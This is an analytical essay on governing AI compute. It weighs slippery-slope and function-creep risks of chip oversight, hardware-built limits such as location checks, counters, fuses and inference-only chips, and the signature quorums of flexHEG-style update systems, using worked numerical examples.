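In a LessWrong reply to the critique, one of the plan's authors argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that governments could make those more authoritarian too. The author added that Plan A would still work acceptably without the open-weight ban and with privacy rules covering much more AI use. If that is right, capping what governments can read would weaken the plan's protection only slightly, but the reply gives no analysis to support the claim.

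A commenter then generalized the objection, arguing that any plan that handles AI risk while spreading power has an otherwise identical version in which its operators keep the power, and that they will always prefer that version. The commenter exempted only a complete shutdown of AI development. The author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator.

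Zvi Mowshowitz collects further reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam accepts the plan's "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian. Mowshowitz thinks Naam exaggerates and has no alternative, though he agrees that the plan would have real downsides, particularly if superintelligence isn't coming. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a pause button that stops everyone's chips, including those of whoever presses it, is a poor tool for persecution, unlike one that stops only selected people's chips. The LessWrong critic doubts that even the general button is neutral, because China could gain by stopping both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

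### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

In *Slippery Slopes* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1985), Frederick Schauer explains what someone making a slippery slope argument has to show. They concede that the first step is acceptable in itself and distinguishable from the feared outcome, but claim that taking it makes that outcome more likely. This is a factual claim, so they have to give a reason to expect the slide in the particular case, such as a vaguely worded limit or later decision-makers who won't understand the limit.

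The relevant quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

cost of the slope = [P(heavy oversight, given light) − P(heavy oversight, given none)] × harm of heavy oversight.

The standing system in the earlier worked example was worth 12 units before any harm from misuse. If heavy oversight in ordinary times would do 100 units of harm, the system is worth building only if it raises the chance of such oversight by less than 12 percentage points. Alexander expects governments to impose most of Plan A's restrictions anyway, and for worse reasons. If he is right, heavy oversight is already likely without the system, and building it would raise the chance only slightly.

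Schauer also observes that the other side can nearly always make its own slippery slope argument. Bostrom, for example, fears that having no oversight could lead people to build a worse system in a panic.

Several objections to Plan A are not slippery-slope arguments. One is that optical taps would be dangerous as soon as they were installed. Schauer treats the worry about giving authority to someone who may misuse it as separate from the slippery-slope argument. A cap at level 3 would answer the objection to optical taps by forbidding them. The slippery-slope argument is harder to answer because it concerns whether the cap would last.

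### Five ways up the levels

Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), asked how one step can lead to a second that many supporters of the first oppose. One way is by making the second step easier to carry out. His best-known example is gun registration, which would let the police know whose homes to visit if a legislature later banned guns. This effect is especially strong between verified use (level 4) and limits on use (level 5), because Larsen and Dean's ceiling needs the same auditors and logs as their disclosure.

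In an example with invented numbers, disclosure costs 6 units, adding a ceiling costs 2 more, and a legislature has 100 members. Forty of them care only about value for money. They think disclosure alone is worth 1 unit and disclosure with a ceiling is worth 5.

| Members | Seats | Ceiling from scratch (cost 8) | Disclosure only (cost 6) | Ceiling once disclosure exists (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
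| Want a ceiling | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Want disclosure, oppose a ceiling | 25 | No | Yes | No |
| Care about value for money | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Votes in favour | | 35 | 60 | 75 |

The 25 members who wanted only disclosure provide the votes for it, then lose when the legislature goes on to adopt a ceiling. If they foresee this, they will vote against disclosure too, and the legislature will get neither. A law that made the government pay companies 3 units in compensation for any ceiling would stop disclosure from leading to one, because the ceiling would then cost 5 units, more than the 4 it adds for the cost-conscious members.

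Laws also change attitudes. Volokh argues that people often take the existence of a law as a sign that what it does is right. Once people are used to an authority knowing where every chip is (level 2), a duty to report what the chips do (level 3) may seem like a minor addition. Alexander's remark about banks relies on similar reasoning, since he cites surveillance that people already tolerate as a reason not to mind a little more. One of his readers replied that the existing surveillance is bad too, so the effect isn't automatic. A legislature could weaken this effect by writing the reason for the limit into the law, for example that large clusters can be dangerous but the state has no general right to know what people compute.

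Small changes get through because voters and legislators have little time and judge a proposal against the rules already in place. Legislators could add a yearly location check (level 2) to an ownership register (level 1) as a technical amendment. If the agency then doubled the frequency nine times, every chip would report more than once a day, although no single doubling would have looked dramatic. The remedy is to list in the law exactly which data the overseer may collect and how often, and to judge each amendment against the original version.

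An early oversight measure can also reduce the number of people left to oppose the next one. Limits and licences (level 5) might drive out small firms that run open-weight models on their own servers, and these firms are among those with the most to lose from remote disabling (level 6). Meanwhile, an agency, its auditors and the sellers of secure chips would have gained a stake in more oversight. The LessWrong critic compares private AI to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because its users don't stand out and anyone can switch to it. The largest AI companies might still resist, since they would have billions at stake, and Nvidia has publicly opposed off switches. Exempting small users, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would keep more of the likely opponents in business.

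Volokh's last mechanism is political momentum. When a movement wins, politicians and donors expect it to win again, so they support its next bill whatever its merits. A law on reported use (level 3) could so help the campaign for audits (level 4). Some supporters count on early steps leading to later ones. Alexander, for example, recommends "low-risk, reversible steps" now that would make decisive moves possible later.

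A law that both sides saw as a bargain would create less momentum for expansion. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make sceptics more open to a slowdown. If none of these events happened, the campaign for a slowdown would lose legitimacy. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anybody would keep such an agreement, since people have already quickly crossed several supposed red lines.

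Volokh explains how these slides can happen but does not estimate how often they do. His list shows where a cap would come under pressure, but only the record of real systems can show how strong that pressure would be.

### Function creep and the ratchet

The slippery slopes Volokh describes normally end in a decision by voters, a legislature or a court, but function creep can happen without one. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, defines it in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) as a change that imperceptibly transforms what a data-processing system properly does and is therefore open to objection.

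An authority that adds next year's chips to its register does not meet this definition, because the register still does the same thing. If trade officials begin to use companies' compute reports to decide which of them deserve export licences, the definition is met, because the reports have a new purpose even though the system is still at level 3. Epoch AI projects that a fixed reporting threshold would go from covering 10 models to covering more than 200. That growth is a borderline case, because the rule stays the same but comes to cover an industry instead of a few giant developers.

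A cap on levels does not limit function creep. A list of permitted users and purposes would help if someone outside the agency can see who opened the records and why.

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, described a more abrupt kind of growth in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a crisis, a government takes new powers quickly and openly. It gives up only some of them when the crisis ends, so it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. The rest persist because officials and businesses that benefit from them defend them, courts have approved them, and the public has grown used to them. Even a power that lapses leaves a precedent, and sometimes a dormant law that a later government can revive.

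For compute oversight, the ratchet would begin with the use its supporters intend. A government at level 3 might go to level 5 in an emergency by imposing a ceiling. If it later lifted the ceiling but kept the auditors, it would be at level 4 when the next emergency began.

False alarms make this worse. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a needless shutdown reduced the system's value from 12 units to 7. Suppose also that powers which outlast an alarm do 100 units of lasting harm. A real emergency would probably lead to such powers with or without the system, since an unprepared government would take emergency powers too. But if only a government that already had the system would act on a false alarm, the system adds 0.10 × 100 = 10 units of expected harm, and its value falls to −3. An expiry clause that halved the lasting harm would raise the value to 2, so in this example the system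 is worth building only with the clause.

### Why lower cost is the hardest mechanism to deny

Supporters of compute oversight must accept that preparation makes tightening easier, because this is what gives oversight its insurance value. They can still dismiss theories about changed attitudes and momentum as speculation about psychology.

Remote disabling is the clearest example of this. It would take at least five and a half years to build, which gives supporters a reason to start early, but a critic would count the delay as a protection. A government that wanted to disable its opponents' chips would have to build the switch first, and in most democracies it would face an election before it finished. Once the switch exists, neither that government nor any later one would face the delay.

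A supporter might reply, as Alexander does about chip factories, that the state can already regulate a few large companies. That makes expansion less of a worry, but it also reduces the insurance value. Inspectors can already reach a known data centre within days, so preparing to send them adds little danger and little protection. A supporter can't claim that preparation hardly increases the government's power but greatly increases its readiness, unless power and readiness depend on different factors.

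Emergency responses and ordinary expansion depend to some extent on different things. An emergency response depends above all on time, while ordinary expansion depends more on money, votes and publicity. Compensating companies, as in the example of the legislature, makes a ceiling less attractive in quiet times without delaying an emergency response. A five-year wait for hardware also discourages expansion, but it rules out an emergency response.

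Stopping a dangerous training run and persecuting people may also require different powers. In an emergency, an authority might only need to halt large clusters, and it could halt all of them without reading what any had computed. Persecution requires choosing targets and usually knowing what they are doing. A switch that worked only on every large cluster at once would keep much of the insurance value and be of little use against a particular company or newspaper. Anyone who could easily declare a false emergency could still abuse it, so the declaration has to be difficult even if everything after it is quick.

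## Limits built into the hardware

A legislature that limits compute oversight by law can remove the limit with another vote. A limit built into the chip would be harder to remove, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. A built-in limit could restrict what data the overseer collects and what the overseer can do to the chip, but not how many chips the rules cover or who sees the records.

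The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Reading workloads or stopping the chip, while its software does nothing else | A more precise location, from closer servers | A software update |
| Fixed-function counter | Reporting anything except a total | Frequent readings, which reveal when work starts and stops | New chips |
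| Read-only code or a burnt fuse | Restoring a missing function through software | Monitoring equipment outside the chip | New chips |
| Answer-only cryptography | Learning more than the agreed answer | A different question | A new approved program, or new chips if the program is read-only |
| Inference-only chip | Practical training of new frontier models | The choice of which models may run | New chips |

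### Location checks

The earlier bound of 1,500 km for a reply within 10 milliseconds is based on the speed of light in empty space. In optical fibre, a signal travels at about 200,000 km/s, or about 1,000 km in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Servers in several directions narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

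*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used reply times to check a cloud machine's location. The test ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world and accepted the true one. One of the 169 reference points gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location, so the overseer has to check its own reference points too.

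CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the American bill of that name, says that software for such a check could not read a model or its data, or slow or stop the chip. The bill also bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a kill switch. But these limits come from the software and the law, not the hardware. The same page lists as an advantage that the check needs only a software update and no new hardware. A later update could therefore make the program report more. Data-centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, partly with monitoring software that Nvidia offers them, so that update would need to collect little new data.

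Signal timing is still less intrusive than on-site inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate both as highly effective but call only the inspections invasive. The overseer learns little from timing while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald also hope that checks developed for export controls will later help to monitor international AI agreements. Nothing in the chip could prevent the same data from being used for this new purpose.

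The precision of the check depends mostly on where the servers are. CAIS Action Fund says it can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. Over fibre, that requires a server within 80 km of the chip, close enough to receive the reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above the estimate Ansari reports for several dozen servers. An authority that began with the cheaper network could go from knowing a chip's country to knowing its town by adding servers, without touching the chip. Adding a random delay to the chip's replies would do little to prevent this, because the authority could repeat the check and keep the fastest reply.

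*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version. A guarantee processor beside the chip would time the signals itself, without identifying the chip to the server. It would then sign only a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area". This would hide the precise location as long as the authority couldn't redraw the area at will. If it could, it might ask whether the chip was in one half of the permitted region, then split whichever half contained the chip and ask again, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the location to 1/1,024 of the region.

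Engineers can also combine a location check with a lock that halts the chip. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio and a lock inside the same package as the chip, with a licensed phone company running a small 5G cell at each approved site. Each time the chip passes the check, it receives a short lease to keep computing, and without a current lease it halts. The radio is meant to make reply times more regular, since every millisecond of variation adds about 100 km of uncertainty about the chip's location. In simulations the variation was 2.6 milliseconds, against 39 on ordinary 5G, and the system rejected every reply that came by fibre from a chip 300 km away. The simulations had only one device per cell, whereas a real cell might serve thousands. Such a system would start as a location check (level 2) but would include remote disabling (level 6) from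 its first day.

### Counters, read-only code and fuses

A fixed-function counter is a circuit that can only add. One built for light oversight would count the operations a chip performed and sign the total. It would have no connection to anything that could reveal the model, the data or the user, so no software update could make it report more than the total.

Existing chips are not like this. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. They also make a poor cap because they already record much more than level 3 requires.

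A counter that reports only a total can still reveal a lot if the overseer reads it often. A quarterly reading shows roughly how busy a chip was, while a reading every second shows when each job starts, pauses and ends. CAIS Action Fund accepts that patterns of power use could reveal a company's training schedule, and frequent counter readings would do the same. The circuit therefore also has to limit how often it signs a total.

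Read-only code is software that the maker fixes in the chip's physical pattern, so nobody can alter it later. It can protect either the overseer or the owner, depending on what the maker puts there. In Petrie's off-switch design, the chip stores the authority's public keys this way, so an owner cannot substitute other keys and issue his own licences. For a cap, the maker would instead fix a program that sends only the permitted data, and the authority could not replace it.

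A one-time fuse is a tiny link in a chip that an electric current breaks permanently. Chipmakers already use fuses to store keys and to disable test connections before a chip goes on sale. They could also burn a fuse to disconnect a circuit that reports detailed activity, and software could not reconnect it later.

Fuses could also ration a power instead of removing it. Suppose a chip has five fuses, and one burns each time the authority halts it. The authority could then respond to five emergencies, but it could not halt the chip every week to enforce ordinary rules. But false alarms would also use up fuses, and after the fifth halt the authority could no longer stop the chip in an emergency.

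All these designs have the same drawback, because a function that nobody can expand is usually also one that nobody can repair. A mistake in the read-only program stays in every chip that has the program until the owner replaces the chip. If someone steals the private key that matches a public key in read-only memory, the authority can't switch to a new key. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections of chips that makers sold as secure, so designers should expect to need repairs.

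Rajaraman and colleagues built on an earlier design in which a chip that failed one location check erased its own key and could never start again. Under their time limit, one honest reply in a thousand arrives too late. With daily checks and independent failures, the erasure rule would permanently disable about 31% of honest chips within a year. The researchers replaced erasure with renewable leases, so an honest chip loses at most one lease period. This is fairer to owners, but it also gives the authority more continuing control, because chips now stop unless the authority keeps signing leases.

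A possible compromise is to fix in hardware only how much data the chip can report. A read-only circuit might let the chip send 2,000 bits a day, or about 250 characters of text. That is enough for a signed total, and the maker could still repair the software that calculates it. If an update made the software copy users' conversations, the chip could not send them. But the chip could still send a short warning that a particular user had done something forbidden, so a narrow channel protects much better against bulk surveillance than against a search for particular people.

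### Cryptography that releases only an answer

Cryptography can let an overseer learn an agreed fact without seeing the data behind it. Suppose three companies used 30, 50 and 20 units of compute, and the overseer needs only the total. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two companies. Each company then adds the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum.

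| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 75 | −60 | 15 | 30 |
| B's figure | 10 | 90 | −50 | 50 |
| C's figure | −35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Published sum | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

The overseer sees only the bottom row and learns that the companies used 100 units in total. Reporting use at level 3 requires only this total. But if C dropped out and the next total was 80, the overseer could guess that C had used 20, so the method needs a rule about how many companies must take part. The method also doesn't show whether a company entered a true figure.

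For a single company, the overseer could rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company's chips would sign a record of the operations in each job. The company would then publish a short fingerprint of all the records, which would keep them secret but prevent the company from changing them later without detection. It would also publish a proof that the operations in those records total less than the legal limit. The overseer would check the proof and learn only that the company had kept to the limit.

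Cryptographers already know how to prove a statement about a sum. Proving that an entire training run followed a set of rules is much harder, because producing the proof takes far more computation than the run itself. In April 2026 Ansari ranked both cryptographic proof of training and on-chip metering among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in the survey. Because metering is immature, even a proof about a sum doesn't yet have trustworthy records to work from.

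Another method, attestation, takes less computation. An approved program inside a secure processor reads the detailed records, calculates the answer and releases only the answer. The overseer then relies on the security of the hardware instead of on mathematics. Attestation did not yet work for jobs spread over many GPUs when Ansari wrote.

None of these methods determines what the overseer may ask. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early account of the guarantee processor, lists a privacy-preserving check that a developer has not used certain types of training data, under rules that the parties could update by agreement. The check might look for instructions for making weapons, but with a different list it could look for banned books. The overseer would learn only a yes or no, but that would be enough for a censor to punish someone.

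If cryptography that reveals only the answer to a question is to limit the data disclosed, the question must also be fixed, for instance in read-only code. A fixed question about total operations is easy to write, but one about dangerous use would have to define danger in advance, and thedavidsj doubts that anyone can identify dangerous uses while keeping the others private.

### Inference-only chips

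In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed a "hardwired pause" in the training of frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. The pause might last ten years. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want it, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

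Unlike running a model, training requires a chip to work out how each of the model's numbers should change, store the new values and share them with the other chips in the cluster. An inference-only chip restricts some of these operations. In the most extreme version, the model's numbers are built into the circuit, so they can't be updated.

Such chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently written into it. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had tested this independently. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips at the same density. Chinese researchers have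 proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

Unlike the other designs, inference-only chips limit the owner instead of the overseer, which could reduce the monitoring needed. Larsen and Dean's ceiling on research requires auditors and detailed logs because the same chip can do research one hour and serve customers the next. If a data centre holds only inference-only chips, the overseer can tell without logs that it isn't training a frontier model. An ownership register and occasional inspections could be enough to confirm that the chips are the kind their owner claims.

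However, Holliday told Nautilus that makers could set the chips to run only approved models. Someone would have to approve the models, which amounts to a licence on use (level 5) that applies every day, not just in emergencies. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen warn in Mint that the existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. The power to choose models would also attract a government that wanted to control what AI systems tell people.

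The first years would need more monitoring, because training-capable chips would still be in use. Fithian says that while factories built up production of the new kind of chip, authorities would have to find and register the vast majority of the training-capable ones and check that they were not being used for training. The tools for that check are still in development. He thinks registration is realistic because expensive equipment leaves long records, and a business that hides a purchase from the tax authorities loses a large deduction.

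The checks would not have to be perfect. According to Fithian, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and a country would find it hard to use that many chips secretly for that long. The three authors admit in Mint that a small run on a single computer may be impossible to detect and that better training methods will make cheating easier to hide. How long the pause can last depends partly on how fast those methods improve.

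The proposal has an advantage over a pause in which companies keep buying ordinary chips, because adding inference-only chips does not speed up a secret training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development, and applies the question to the five-year pause in Plan A. If a country's training-capable compute triples in a year, a run that would have taken twelve months takes only four, so its rival has less time to react.

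Nobody can relax a hardwired limit on individual chips. If a university needed to train a model for medical research, it could not use its inference-only chips. One proposal is to create internationally governed sites where scientists could use training-capable chips openly. If the pause turned out to be unnecessary, factories would have to start making training-capable chips again.

The chips could also make an emergency harder to handle. Suppose researchers discover that an approved model helps people make a dangerous weapon. On ordinary chips, a company can replace the model within hours. According to ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, nobody can fix or replace a hardwired model without a new chip. The HC1 has some writable memory for small additions that adjust the model's behaviour, and these might be enough to correct a minor fault. To build a different model into the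 chip, Taalas changes two of about 100 metal layers, which takes roughly two months according to falkai's *AI baked into silicon*. Owners would then have to replace the cards.

*Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It describes a less drastic option. An international authority could limit the speed of chips or the connections between them to permit inference but not training. If these limits are adjustable settings, the authority can relax or tighten them for one data centre at a time. The ability to tighten them makes them more useful in an emergency but also easier to abuse.

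### How quickly new chips escape an old cap

A hardware cap on oversight applies only to the chips that contain it. A government that wanted heavier oversight could require more intrusive controls in new chips without changing the old ones. The cap would then cover a shrinking share of the world's compute.

If the stock of compute multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires any chips, the share made under the new rule after *t* years is 1 − 1/*g*^*t*. When the stock doubles every year, new chips make up half of it after one year and three-quarters after two. Growth has recently been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of its data, reports average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

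| Yearly growth in total compute | New chips' share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 3 times (2025) | 67% | 89% |
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 70% | 91% |

Epoch AI's 90% range for average growth is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. At those rates, new chips would make up 63% to 76% of the stock after one year and 86% to 94% after two. Retirements of old chips would raise these shares slightly. These figures assume that every new chip follows the rule from the first day, but the market switches quickly to new designs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one recent model, the B300, made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling at the time.

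A hardware cap therefore delays expansion but doesn't prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years to develop. At recent growth rates, a government starting without a design would need about four years to bring 91% of compute under heavier controls. With a finished design, the delay would fall to about two years, so research into heavier controls weakens the cap even before anyone installs them.

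Fast growth is also a problem for supporters of early preparation. If the stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026 grows 3.3-fold a year during two years of development, about 220 million H100 equivalents without the new controls will be in use when the first controlled chip leaves the factory. If growth then slowed to 1.3-fold a year, new chips would make up only 41% of the stock two years later. A slowdown would make an existing cap last longer, but a government would also have to wait longer for an off-switch that worked on most chips.

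Governments could avoid some of the wait by adding equipment to old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take one to two years to develop a guarantee processor that sits beside an existing chip, and another year to manufacture and fit it. The difficulty is finding the chips, which might require voluntary reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers. A government with a complete ownership register would already know where they were, so even level 1 would make it easier for that government to get round a hardware cap.

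Limits built into a chip can't prevent shutdowns or surveillance that use equipment outside it, so a law would have to. Someone can stop a chip that has no off-switch by cutting the electricity to the building, and a government could tap the cables that carry users' answers even if the chip itself reports only a total.

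## Who can change the rules

Nobody can repair a limit fixed in the hardware, so some designers would let a chip's rules change but restrict who may change them. The most detailed such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), pairs AI chips with the guarantee processor described earlier. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, had the original idea, and the agency commissioned a three-part study that appeared in April 2025. A working flexHEG chip could operate at almost any level of oversight, depending on the rules its guarantee processor was running.

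### The parts of a flexHEG chip

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read, encrypt or block the data and instructions that pass in and out, and sign statements about them. In *Part II*, the study's technical volume, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour building it into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which a data centre can buy from a different maker.

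The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One version has a fine conducting mesh in its walls and sensors with their own battery. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the enclosure then wipes the secret keys so the chip can no longer sign anything. It can also disable the chip permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview volume, keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, because otherwise anyone able to send the chip an update could also destroy it.

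The ruleset is the program that the guarantee processor enforces. Suppose it limits training runs to 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and attaches to all outgoing data a list of how many operations each contributing chip performed. The list prevents double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a running total on A would come to 5,000. The list shows that 2,000 of these were A's own operations, counted twice. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

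A developer could try to cheat by stopping a training run at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose allowing large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has checked them or they are at least three months old. A developer who wanted ten times the permitted computation would then need about 30 months.

The planned system still needed a good deal of research. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million and wanted it ready for large data centres by 2027. The overview volume and thedavidsj both express doubt that a chip can always distinguish a dangerous use from a harmless one.

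### How an update reaches the chip

Changing the ruleset takes five steps:

1. Engineers write new firmware, the basic software of the guarantee processor, and publish the code so that chip owners can read it.
2. Each signatory who approves the update computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a private key.
3. The owner loads the firmware and the signatures. They can arrive by any route, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out.
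4. The guarantee processor computes the fingerprint again and checks each signature against its list of public keys. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates and counts the rest.
5. If at least *k* of the *n* listed signatories have signed, it installs the firmware. It then rejects older versions, so the owner can't go back.

An owner could decline to install stricter rules. This does no harm if the chip only proves facts to outsiders, because each signed statement shows which rules the chip was running. But to enforce new rules, the authority needs a way to make owners install them. Petrie and Aarne would use expiring licences, as in Petrie's off-switch design. Each licence would specify the oldest firmware the chip may run.

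Any system with forced updates makes remote disabling (level 6) possible, regardless of its rules, because the signatories can stop every chip by not signing updates. According to the overview volume, this is the only dependable kind of off-switch, because an owner could block a stop signal.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the volume on international agreements, recognise that one signatory could hold all the others to ransom this way. In their basic scheme, each update lasts perhaps three months, and every signatory must approve its replacement. If the signatories can't agree on one, a majority can extend the current version. But a state might publicly approve stricter rules and then secretly help to extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to hold the other signatories to ransom.

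### Who might hold the keys

At one extreme, the chip's owner sets the rules. A company could lock its chips to a rule for a year if a rival did the same. Neither could undo its own lock, and each could verify the other's, but no outsider could tighten the rule during that year. Alternatively, a single government could license every chip in its territory. It could then act quickly, but it could also shut down one particular company.

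Most of the study is about sharing the keys among states. If changes require unanimity, each signatory has a veto, so the rules can only be as strict as the least worried signatory will accept. Under a *k*-of-*n* vote, a majority could slow down the type of chip that one country mainly uses, or threaten to do so unless that country shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason.

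Proposals for flexHEG include several safeguards against abuse. Governments would put it only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices, and would commit themselves, perhaps in their constitutions, to using it only against threats to international security. Several states would have to sign each rule. Chips could also have a baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum that they fall back on when their current rules lapse. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that would limit only how many chips can work together, so small-scale computing would stay unrestricted whatever the signatories did.

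The baseline comes closest to a true cap. If engineers find a security hole in it, they can't force owners to install a repair, which is the usual drawback of a true cap. The baseline is also hard to set, because a more generous one protects owners better but leaves the authority less to govern.

Another safeguard is to use flexHEG only for verification (level 4), without enforcement. But an owner would have little choice about providing proof if refusing meant losing a licence or paying a fine, and the overview volume acknowledges that a government could compel the proof. Aarne and Petrie are therefore too optimistic when they argue that verification alone would give governments hardly any new coercive power because the owner always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse.

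Their strategic argument for stopping at verification is better. They compare two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each country, winning a race be worth *W*, and losing it be worth nothing. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the country that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Breaking it does not pay as long as

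*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74%. Under verification alone, the other country notices the breach and can start racing at once, so *q* stays near one half. Under enforced rules, *q* would be higher, because a country that had secretly found a way around them would be racing a rival whose chips were still restricted. The threshold is sensitive to these values and drops to 56% with *W* = 2. But if the argument is right, an international system capped at level 4 could keep much of its insurance value.

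### Dalrymple's criteria

In *flexHEG*, a talk given in February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) set out what a system must do to qualify as flexHEG. The owner should be able to trust that the chip will never covertly spy on them, whatever firmware it later receives. The authority should be able to trust that the owner can't run forbidden computations, even with help from a foreign government. Every function should work on a machine that receives data but sends none.

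The policies should be public, apart from confidential material such as some security tests, and the authority should have no secret way to shut down an owner's work. The authority should be able to change the policies very fast, "like every 10 minutes maybe", to respond to an AI catastrophe. A quorum should also be able to change the rules for making updates, including the quorum requirement itself.

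The length of a chip's licence limits how quickly an emergency rule change takes effect. If chips renewed three-month licences on dates spread evenly through the year, half of them could still be running the old rules six weeks after an update. With ten-minute licences, all of them would have the new rules within ten minutes. But the signatories would have to issue more than 50,000 rounds of licences a year, so machines would do the routine signing, and a fault in those machines could stop the world's AI chips within minutes. People would still need time to decide on a substantive change, so ten-minute licences would be useful mainly for measures they had already discussed.

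Dalrymple wants a changeable quorum so that one country or a few could start the system and others could join later without new chips. The same feature lets any group large enough to change the quorum get around a cap in the ruleset. Suppose that raising oversight above level 3 takes four of five signatures, while routine changes, including changes to the list of signatories, take three. Three signatories can get around the four-signature requirement by removing the other two, appointing two allies and then raising the level with all five signatures. Requiring four signatures for every change closes this loophole, but any four signatories who agree once can still abolish the cap and expel the member who objected.

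Dalrymple's answer is to allow updates that irreversibly restrict later ones, so that a quorum could permanently rule out certain policies. This would set a real limit even after the chip had left the factory. In the overview volume, published two months later, he and his co-authors judged this most likely infeasible in early versions. The chip would need a permanent bottom layer of code that recognised a forbidden rule, so engineers would have to define "kill switch" or "phoning home" precisely enough to cover programs not yet written. The volume adds that whoever sets the rules may not want to restrict their own later choices.

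A cruder restriction is already possible, which is to let owners decline updates. They will accept only updates that loosen the rules, so oversight can never become stricter. That protects owners very well against expansion, but it also rules out tightening the rules in an emergency.

### How many signatures

Where the cap depends on a quorum, the number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose five signatories decide independently, and each approves a warranted tightening with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2. These values are invented. The chance that at least three approve a warranted request is

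10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals. The table gives the results for each quorum. The figures in its last two columns are calculated without assuming independence for unwarranted requests.

| Signatures needed | Warranted requests passed | Unwarranted, independent signatories | Unwarranted, with shared panic | Unwarranted, one government controls three |
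|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94.2% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.03% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

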